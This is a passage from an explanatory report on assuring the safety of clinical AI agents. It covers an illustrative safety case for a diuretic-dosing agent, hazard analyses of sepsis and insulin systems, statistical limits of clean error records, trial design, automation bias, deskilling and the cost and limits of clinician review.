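| Scoping | A description of the component and the hazards it can contribute to | A misread dose can lead to a wrong order |
| Safety requirements | Measurable requirements, each traced to a hazard | The component finds the true dose in 99.5% of charts |
| Data management | Data sets, with checks that they suit the requirements | Charts that include letters contradicting the medication list |
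| Model learning | The model and a record of the design choices | Model version, instructions and any further training |
| Verification | Results on data kept apart from development | 2,000 charts for which a pharmacist confirmed the dose with the patient |
| Deployment | Tests inside the whole system and a plan for monitoring | Trials with the clinic's own record software |

The data and learning stages are hard to complete for an agent built on a general language model, because the product company rents the model and usually can't document what its developer trained it on. The company can still write requirements and verify the finished component, but more of the safety case then depends on those tests and on controls outside the model.

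### A safety case for the diuretic agent

The safety case below is invented. It covers only dose changes at level A3, where the agent acts within limits the cardiologist set. Its top claim is that the agent's changes to furosemide doses are acceptably safe for adults with stable heart failure in this clinic.

The context narrows that claim. The agent may prescribe between 20 and 80 mg a day and make one change a week. Before any increase, it needs a normal potassium result from the past three days. The claim covers patients who already take furosemide and weigh themselves daily, but not patients on dialysis or anyone who can't reliably answer questions by phone. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes the same kind of division, with software acting alone on cases that meet set criteria and assisting a clinician with the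 rest.

"Acceptably safe" also needs a definition that the system could fail to meet. Here the clinic requires that patients have no more hospital admissions or dangerous potassium levels than under usual care, and that dose increases made despite a low potassium result account for fewer than 1 in 10,000 dose changes.

| Hazard | Causes | Controls | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
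| Dose raised while potassium is low | Old result, damaged sample, another patient's result | Separate software blocks the increase without a recent, normal, unflagged result for this patient | Tests with missing, old, low, flagged and mismatched results | Damage the laboratory missed; potassium that fell after the test |
| Change based on the wrong current dose | Outdated medication list, unread letter | Agent compares the list with pharmacy records and the patient's account, and escalates if they differ | Pharmacist phones a random sample of patients | Patient and pharmacy record are both wrong |
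| Dose raised in a patient who is dehydrated or whose kidneys are failing | Vomiting, ibuprofen, a new scale | Fixed questions before each increase; recent kidney test | Simulated patients who mention ibuprofen only if asked; follow-up blood tests | Patient forgets or misunderstands |
| Needed increase comes late | Lost sample, no weight reading, unanswered escalation | A timer alerts a named nurse | Unannounced drills at night and weekends | Nobody can reach the patient |
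| Order differs from the decision | "Twice daily" instead of "once daily", wrong chart, order never created | Separate software reads the active order back and compares it | Order logs, deliberate faults | Patient misreads the message |

The clinic can show that the agent raised doses only after a normal potassium result from the past three days. Because nobody knows a patient's potassium between tests, this doesn't prove that the agent never raises a dose while potassium is low. To argue that the patient is safe, the clinic also has to assume that potassium rarely falls from normal to dangerous within three days on an unchanged dose.

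The clinic can check this assumption in its old records by finding patients who had two tests within three days and counting the falls. Doctors mostly repeat a test that soon when they are worried, so the count will probably be higher than it would be for stable patients. A small planned study that repeated the blood test in 200 ordinary patients would give a better figure.

The rows of the table also share weak points. If the connection to the record system stops updating without warning, the potassium check and the dose check will both use old data. The clinic can't treat them as two independent safeguards until it has a separate alarm for a stale connection. Unrecorded facts are harder to deal with. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that unmeasured fluid losses are missing from the electronic record, so software may recommend more fluid for a patient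 who a clinician can see already has too much. An AI agent that adjusts diuretics and infers fluid from weight alone could make the opposite mistake and remove fluid from a patient who has too little.

The case must also state when the agent loses authority. According to Kallur, the American Medical Association's framework holds that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The clinic could respond to trouble in three ways:

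- It withholds a single dose change and escalates when there is no valid potassium result, or when the patient and the pharmacy record disagree about the dose.
- It returns all dose changes to A2 after one increase despite a low result, after a change of model, or when the pharmacist's phone checks find the wrong current dose in more than 2% of patients.
- It suspends the agent if an order reaches the wrong chart, the record connection fails, or nobody is on duty to take escalations.

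These triggers are useful only if the clinic can detect them. If the agent has the wrong dose for 2% of patients and the pharmacist phones 50 patients a month, she has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding no errors that month. The clinic needs to make more calls or combine results from several months. It also needs a fallback with enough staff to take over, or nobody will dare to use the second and third responses.

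The ideas of withholding, downgrading and suspending authority come from Liu and Liu, whose "autonomy safety case" bases a grant of authority on evidence from the particular deployment and on the remaining risks. They add an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the agent may do and under which conditions. In the invented case, that record would hold the dose limits and the list of eligible patients. Their approach differs from an ordinary safety case mainly in what each justification covers. A hospital can write one DCB0160 case for a whole product, but Liu and Liu assign autonomy to each pairing of task and action, so ordering potassium tests and changing doses would need separate justifications. They say their examples illustrate how to classify actions and don't establish that any delegated action is safe.

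### A sepsis policy redesigned around one hazard

Jia, Lawton and colleagues tried the method on a published sepsis-dosing policy. Like the AI Clinician, the policy chooses among five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses, but it uses a neural network to estimate the value of each choice. The team first mapped the hospital workflow, in which the doctor writes down a dose, sees the software's recommendation and then makes the final decision. This order lets a later trial measure how much the software changes doctors' decisions.

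Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then looked for hazards with a fixed set of prompts: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. They found six hazards for vasopressors, including giving no drug, giving the wrong drug and giving a drug late. They set "early" aside because doctors still disagree about whether earlier treatment helps.

The team focused on sudden dose changes. Norepinephrine acts and wears off within minutes, so a sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor who accepts bad advice, and wrote requirements for the causes that arose within the learned policy. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the policy's recommendations be "close to clinician practice".

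Doctors made at least one jump of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive doses in 3% of the 2,160 test patients. The original policy recommended at least one in 35%. Its developers had checked its performance, but nothing in its training had discouraged such jumps.

The redesign made two changes. The policy received a new input, the change from the patient's previous dose, and its training included an extra penalty:

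penalty = λ × max(|recommended dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, 8% of patients had a large jump, a reduction of 77.5%.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues consider the requirement met. That is generous, since 8% is nearly three times the doctors' rate and the requirement didn't define "close" numerically. The 0.75 threshold also misses jumps between the lowest non-zero dose and the highest. Their typical values are 0.04 and 0.786, a difference of 0.746, so these jumps are neither counted nor penalised. In practice, only a jump between no drug and the highest dose counts as large. Still, the hazard analysis exposed dangerous behaviour that the usual performance measures had missed, and the team could fix much of it before any patient was at risk.

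Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. They defined four unsafe decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each one. Clinicians made one of these decisions at 2.2% of 984,269 recorded decision points. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 2.0% and the retrained version at 1.9%.

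The improvement is modest, and the definition of "unsafe" is debatable. When mean blood pressure was below 55 mm Hg, clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 53.7% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some decisions counted as unsafe were reasonable, and the policy scores better for avoiding them.

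*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which tested clinicians in a physical simulation, acknowledges the same difficulty. There is no agreed right dose in sepsis, so an independent panel of intensive care doctors checked that most clinicians would consider the study's "unsafe" recommendations inappropriate. Using a panel makes the "unsafe" label less arbitrary but ties it to current practice, so a policy that improved on current practice could be judged unsafe.

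Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient. Neither they nor Jia, Lawton and colleagues ran a trial on patients. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most evidence on AI for fluid treatment is still retrospective and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

### An insulin agent that mistakes pounds for kilograms

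Conversation adds hazards that a dosing policy with numerical inputs doesn't have. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a York doctoral thesis (Aftab, 2025), examines a prototype that calculates daily insulin for women with diabetes in pregnancy. A learned model extracts the woman's weight and trimester from her messages. Fixed code then multiplies the weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester.

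A woman in her third trimester who weighs 70 kg should get 63 units. If she types "154", her weight in pounds, and the agent reads it as kilograms, it does the arithmetic correctly but gets 139 units. Atman's design for heart failure, in which a language model supplies the inputs to a rules engine, is open to the same kind of error.

Aftab found this hazard by asking, for each message in the conversation, what would happen if it were missing, too small, too large or something other than expected. He rated its severity catastrophic. The National Health Service risk matrix he used combines severity with likelihood, and a catastrophic hazard scores at least 3 out of 5 even when it is very unlikely. A score of 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical.

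The thesis derives seven requirements. For example, the agent must ask for weight in kilograms and repeat the values back before it calculates. The wording of the confirmation matters. A woman who weighs 154 pounds will say yes to "154, is that right?", but "154 kilograms, which is about 340 pounds" would give her a chance to notice the wrong unit.

One branch of Aftab's argument ends in a diamond, marking a goal that he acknowledges is unsupported. The model can be confidently wrong, and a wrong weight within the plausible range could pass every other check. In a separate prototype that classified symptoms, he showed that a measure of the model's uncertainty averaged 0.098 on familiar messages and 2.025 on unfamiliar ones, so software could use it to trigger a handover. He had not built this monitor into the insulin agent. Even with it, the unit error might go undetected, because "154" is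 an ordinary answer to a question about weight.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a clinic examines *n* independent cases and finds no harmful errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

In Utah's Doctronic pilot, a medication group can leave full physician review after 250 prescriptions. If none of those 250 involves a harmful error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harmful error rate is 1.2%. A clinic that makes 200 dose changes a week makes 10,400 a year, so it could still make up to about 124 harmful errors a year.

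To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the clinic needs 29,956 cases without a harmful error, which would take nearly three years. If it finds one harmful error, it needs about 47,400 cases in total.

These figures are the best case. Each row below starts from 250 cases with no recorded harmful error and breaks one condition behind the formula:

| Problem | Example | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 independent cases, perfect review | 1.2% |
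| Cases depend on one another | 50 patients with five changes each; the agent gets all five right or all five wrong | 5.8% |
| Reviewers miss errors | They notice half of the harmful ones | 2.4% |
| The dangerous situation is rare | Only five patients had low potassium | 45% for those patients |
| The model changes | The vendor replaces it after case 150 | 3.0% for the new model |

If reviewers notice half of the errors, a clean record across 50 patients puts an upper bound of about 12% on the error rate. It puts no bound on errors that come from an outdated list the reviewer also relies on.

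Rare situations are the hardest to cover in a safety case. If 2% of patients have low potassium, the clinic must collect about 15,000 cases to see the 299 such patients it needs to bound the error rate for that group at 1%. A harmless scheduling slip and a fatal dose also count equally in an overall error rate, so the clinic has to set separate limits for severe harms.

Frequent model changes can make the target unreachable for a single clinic. If the developer releases a new version every three months, the clinic sees only 2,600 cases on each version and cannot show a bound below about 0.12%. Around a dozen clinics would have to pool their cases to reach 1 in 10,000, and their patients and record systems would need to be similar enough for the cases to be counted together.

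In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) found little research on whether validation evidence stays valid over time. Of 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, they classed only 14 as mainly about this question, compared with 105 mainly about behaviour. They also explain that retesting only the part that changed isn't enough, because an agent's failures often come from the way its model, memory, tools and users interact over many steps. A new model can therefore cause errors in a tool that passed all its own tests.

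### From simulation to a randomised trial

Evidence usually comes first from simulation, then from shadow mode, supervised use and finally a randomised trial. Each stage exposes patients to more risk from the agent and provides evidence that the earlier stages couldn't.

Simulation is the only stage that can produce rare dangers on demand. A team can create 300 simulated patients with low potassium in an afternoon. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) tests clinical conversation agents this way, with a language model playing the patient. The study ran five agents through a total of 2,100 dialogues covering 14 hazard scenarios. If the dialogues were spread evenly, each agent met each hazard 30 times, and 30 runs without a failure would put the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that hazard at about 9.5%. More dialogues are easy to run, but they can't show whether real patients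 would answer the way the simulated ones do.

Shadow mode replaces the invented patients with the clinic's real charts, including those with missing letters. The clinic can count the agent's wrong proposals, but not the harm they would have done. In supervised use, at A2, patients take the doses that the cardiologist approves, so the clinic learns whether orders arrive, patients understand the messages and staff answer escalations. But it doesn't learn how patients fare when the agent acts alone, because the cardiologist stops some of its errors.

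Showing that requires comparing patients under the agent at A3 with similar patients under other care, and random assignment is the most reliable way to make the groups similar. The Hindustan Times column cites a 2026 Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. An agent could likewise choose doses that experts prefer without keeping more people out of hospital.

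A trial can establish an agent's average effect on hospital admissions, but it may be too small to assess rare harms. Suppose 20% of heart failure patients go into hospital within six months, and the clinic wants to rule out that the agent raises this by two percentage points or more. With the usual error rates (2.5% for wrongly passing the agent and 20% for wrongly failing it), the trial needs about 6,300 patients in each group. If the agent makes four dose changes per patient, it makes 25,200 in total, and a harm that occurs once in 10,000 changes would show up two or three times. The clinic therefore has to rely on simulation, hazard controls and monitoring for the rarest harms.

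People disagree about whether every system needs such a trial. PHTI, a US institute that evaluates health technology, held a workshop in November 2025 with health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal agencies. Participants thought models may change too fast for a trial of each one, let alone each version, though the institute notes that others still call for trial-level evidence. Participants also discussed validating a principle, such as "safe medication adjustment", once, so that later products using the same dosing logic would only have to show that they conform to it. This could work for a fixed rules engine, but it works much less well for a language model that reads charts, because a new model can supply different facts to the same dosing logic.

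### Compared with what?

The safety case for the diuretic agent rests on the claim that patients will have no more hospital admissions than under "usual care", and the choice of comparison can decide whether the agent passes. Suppose 12% of patients are admitted within six months if they get everything the guidelines recommend, 20% under the care the clinic's patients actually receive, and 30% if nobody manages their treatment. An agent with a 16% admission rate would fail against guideline care, but pass against usual care and easily pass against no care.

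The workshop's participants felt strongly that an agent should be compared with the care local patients get now, because only about half of patients receive guideline care. Only one in four US patients with high blood pressure, the workshop's main example, has it under control. Requiring an agent to match ideal care, which few patients receive, could leave the rest with nothing.

A local baseline lets a company pass with a worse agent where care is worse, so the poorest patients could end up with the least safe software. Rajiva Gupta, the doctor who wrote the Hindustan Times column, warns against AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. Comparing an agent only with usual care also leaves out other ways to improve bad care. If a nurse working from a dosing protocol could cut admissions to 14% for the same money, an agent at 16% would be the worse choice even though it beats usual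 care. Many of the workshop's participants also stood to gain from a lower standard.

Comparing the agent with no care is confusing when the drug it controls can injure patients. People who take no diuretic can't get low potassium from one. The agent would therefore prevent hospital admissions but also cause injuries that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and a single overall score wouldn't show both effects.

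A clinic can test an agent against two standards together. For patients' overall outcomes, the right comparison is usual care, or the best alternative the clinic could afford. Preventable errors, such as raising a dose despite a low potassium result, need a fixed limit, however common they are in ordinary practice. The workshop's participants also wanted minimum safety standards, which could become stricter if adverse events increased. Jia, Lawton and colleagues used clinicians' behaviour as the standard for a single hazard. This is convenient when records show what clinicians did, but an agent could meet that standard while repeating any bad habits they had.

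### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want to deploy the system. They start from the claim that it is safe and look for evidence to support it, an approach the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised for encouraging confirmation bias. She argues that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard cautionary example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A clinic whose agent has run for a year without a reported injury could easily make the same assumption.

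Safety engineers have proposed several remedies. Writers can list the ways each claim could be false and leave the unanswered ones visible, as Aftab did with his unsupported goal. They can set pass marks before testing, which would have settled whether 8% was "close" to 3%. They can also write a separate argument for how much confidence each piece of evidence deserves. The clinic can pay outsiders to look for flaws in the case, though the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, which the inquiry also criticised.

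There is little evidence that these remedies work. The sepsis redesign shows that looking for hazards can uncover a real one, but it had no comparison team working without the method. Aftab also built a safety case for an agent that phones patients after cataract surgery in several National Health Service trusts, and evaluated it by interviewing three people. He concluded that the method helps identify failures that depend on context and makes requirements easier to trace. Three people's opinions can't show that patients are safer or that reviewers would have caught a bad argument.

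His insulin case contains a small inconsistency that a reviewer should catch. In the list of requirements, SR-DM-01 refers to tests of the dose calculation, but in the argument about wrong doses it refers to a check that rejects implausible weights. Neither would stop the unit error, because 154 kg is a plausible weight. Researchers could test the remedies by planting mistakes of this kind in safety cases and counting how many reviewers find them with and without each remedy.

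## Clinician review as a safeguard

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues note that nearly every clinical agent in use has a person checking its work, and that standard benchmarks don't measure the labour of catching an agent's errors. A safety case that relies on a clinician's approval therefore needs a figure for the share of wrong orders the clinician would stop, which the agent's own test scores can't provide.

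### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the agent proposes to raise furosemide from 40 mg to 80 mg for a patient who already takes 80 mg. To stop the order, her cardiologist needs time to check beyond the proposal and access to the letter recording the change to 80 mg. He needs the skill to recognise that a 2 kg weight gain on 80 mg is a different problem from the same gain on 40 mg, and the authority to reject the order without a manager complaining about the queue. He also needs a reason to suspect this order, because nobody reviewing forty proposals a day investigates each one as if it were wrong.

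If one of these is missing, the others may not help. For example, a cardiologist who reads only the agent's summary won't see the letter, even with more time. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to software more often when its output is harder to verify, so a direct link to the letter might help more than an extra minute.

A clinic can have people review the agent's work at three different times:

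| Form of review | What the reviewer does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Authorises every order before it takes effect | Correct orders wait too |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Watches orders go out and can cancel one or stop the agent | The reviewer must notice before the patient takes the dose |
| Later audit | Examines all or some orders afterwards | Patients have already taken the doses |

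Monitoring works better for tablets than for infusions because clinicians have more time to stop a change before it reaches the patient. If the agent changes a morning tablet dose at 10 a.m. on Monday, a nurse has until Tuesday morning to cancel it. An audit mostly protects later patients because it usually happens after treatment, and a small audit finds few errors. If 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong and auditors read a random 5%, they will see one wrong order on average, and about a third of the time they will see none.

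### Automation bias in physicians who use language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

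Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half the recommendations in the flawed set were still correct. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians consulted the ChatGPT recommendations. But the control group had correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from help that the other physicians missed. Separating that from the harm of being misled would require a third group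 working without ChatGPT.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose cases were deliberately difficult. In some consultations, chosen at random, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor talked. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it.

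When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09), and one of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The 38.8% is more worrying for anyone relying on review, because those doctors made the same mistake as the software without seeing its answer. A reviewer whose own first guess matches the agent's error has no reason to question it. The overlap is probably smaller in routine cases, since the researchers picked hard ones.

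Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had first shown them ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a good agent would build trust in the same way by being right for months.

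One trial in ordinary care provides contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell the notes apart. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would have caught a wrong recommendation, because the trial didn't deliberately include any.

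### Does skill fade with routine use?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

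The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI) because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, with or without AI. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be chance highs returning to normal. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

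A prospective trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The difference between before and after was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

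Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate could therefore be a temporary drop in attention that ends once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI much, since their detection rate didn't improve while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues cite a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection held steady over three years, though doctors may have been improving for other reasons over such a long period.

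Lasting loss of skill is therefore unproven, but a cardiologist who approves an agent's doses every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors, because he is never without the software for long. If his attention drops, he becomes a worse reviewer and may also be less ready to take over in an outage. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

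### When software checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses AI to review clinicians' work rather than the reverse. Its clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, write their notes and treatment plans as usual. A tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the notes in the background and warns them if something looks wrong. The clinician decides whether to change anything.

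In 2025 Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so most errors remained.

Clinicians ignored many warnings at first. More than a third of visits ended with a serious warning unresolved, about the same share as in the comparison group, whose clinicians couldn't see the warnings. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians and tracked how they responded, and the share fell to about a fifth. Warnings can prevent errors only if clinicians act on them, so the benefit came from the tool and the coaching together.

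The next study was the randomised Kenyan trial that the Hindustan Times column cited. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, it enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Blinded reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool, but epocrates reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* likewise reports better decisions but no significant short-term change for patients.

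Failure was rare in both groups, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. If the groups were equal in size, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points better with AI to 0.8 points worse, and it would be wider after allowing for patients who shared a clinician. Many primary care illnesses also clear up whatever the clinician does, and some benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist confirmed. Without the tool she would have sent the child home, and he might well have been no worse 14 days later.

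Expert reviewers judged more than 90% of 1,000 serious warnings safe and appropriate, which leaves up to 100 that they didn't. The trial linked no serious adverse event to the tool. Njeri and her colleagues had already examined the patient and made a plan, so they could check a bad warning against their own judgement. A cardiologist who opens a queue of finished orders hasn't yet formed a judgement to check them against. The Kenyan results are good evidence for using AI to advise clinicians who stay in control, but they don't show that clinicians can supervise an agent that acts first.

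### How much review costs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An agent proposes 1,000 orders, and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. Reviewers spend either 30 seconds or three minutes on each order and catch either 60% or 90% of the wrong ones.

| Time per order | Share of errors caught | Reviewer hours | Wrong orders stopped | Wrong orders that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
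| 30 seconds | 60% | 8.3 | 12 | 8 |
| 30 seconds | 90% | 8.3 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 minutes | 60% | 50 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 minutes | 90% | 50 | 18 | 2 |

If longer review raises the catch rate from 60% to 90%, the clinic spends nearly 42 extra hours to stop six more wrong orders, or about seven hours per order. That could be worthwhile if the orders are dangerous. But the extra time may not help. Reviewers who spend three minutes rereading the agent's own summary could still catch only 60% of wrong orders, while those who see the pharmacy record beside the order might catch 90% in 30 seconds.

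Reviewers also reject some correct orders. If they wrongly reject 5% of the 980 correct orders, they delay treatment for 49 patients while stopping at most 18 wrong orders. Nearly three in four rejections would then be mistakes, and reviewers who learn this may start to doubt their suspicions.

As an agent becomes more accurate, reviewing its orders becomes harder to do well and to justify. If 0.2% of orders are wrong, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each will see, on average, one wrong order in every 25 hours of work. Staying alert for that long is difficult, and the clinic will be tempted to stop paying for the review. Whether it can safely stop depends on how much harm the two wrong orders per thousand could do.

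### What prescribers said they would accept

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. Few supported letting an agent prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 5% or lower for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions, and 14% for the same refills in patients with complex conditions.

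The survey then described an agent that escalates when its confidence falls below a set level. A well-calibrated agent's confidence matches its accuracy, so when it reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Respondents rated agents on a five-point scale where 3 meant "about as safe as an agent that never escalates". On average, they rated a calibrated agent safer than that, at 3.71, and an uncalibrated one less safe, at 2.06.

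About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without calibrated escalation. LaRocco and colleagues reasonably read this as support for requiring escalation, but it doesn't mean that two-thirds would accept an agent that has it. The question offered no option for people who would refuse in any case, and since so few supported autonomous prescribing, many of those who chose this answer would probably refuse even with escalation.

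Two scenarios concerned what the screen should show when an agent escalates. In the first, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour one. In the second, the agent's training data included few patients like the one being treated. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar patient |
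|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Hiding the recommendation in the second case makes sense given the evidence on automation bias, because a suggestion about a case outside the agent's experience could sway the clinician. But fewer than half of respondents wanted this, and a clinic that imposes it will annoy many of its staff. Neither display helps when the agent is confidently wrong, as with the outdated medication list.

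The survey also described four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the agent prescribed. In all four, respondents held organisations more responsible than individuals. When a clinician had reviewed and agreed with the order, respondents assigned the clinician slightly more responsibility if the agent had reported low rather than high confidence (0.16 more on a scale from 0 to 5). LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when uncertainty is acknowledged and they can make a real judgement, though a difference this small is weak evidence for that. In written comments, some respondents feared they would be blamed anyway.

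Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and they answered questions about hypothetical agents. Their views might change after a year with a good or bad one. According to one comment, refill requests let a clinician notice when a patient is overdue for a visit. If an agent handled those requests, error counts would not capture the loss of that opportunity.

### Remedies

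The most direct experimental evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians who had received AI training. The trial again used six written cases and planted errors in three of the recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

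The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which worked. The traffic light is more likely to have worked, because it gives the physician a reason to suspect a particular case, though general accuracy figures may help too. Explanations are less reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the software's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

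Selective escalation saves time by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose the agent from the earlier example escalates 200 of its 1,000 orders, and reviewers spend three minutes on each, or 10 hours in total, and catch 90% of the errors among them. If the escalated cases include 14 of the 20 wrong orders, about seven wrong orders still reach patients, roughly as many as after a 30-second look at every order. If they include only six, nearly 15 reach patients. The clinic can find out which is true only by also checking a random sample of the orders the agent did not escalate. *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a consensus framework that is not peer-reviewed, recommends testing escalation triggers adversarially, ranking alerts by priority and preserving the clinician's power to override. These recommendations are sensible, but they are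 expert opinion rather than study findings.

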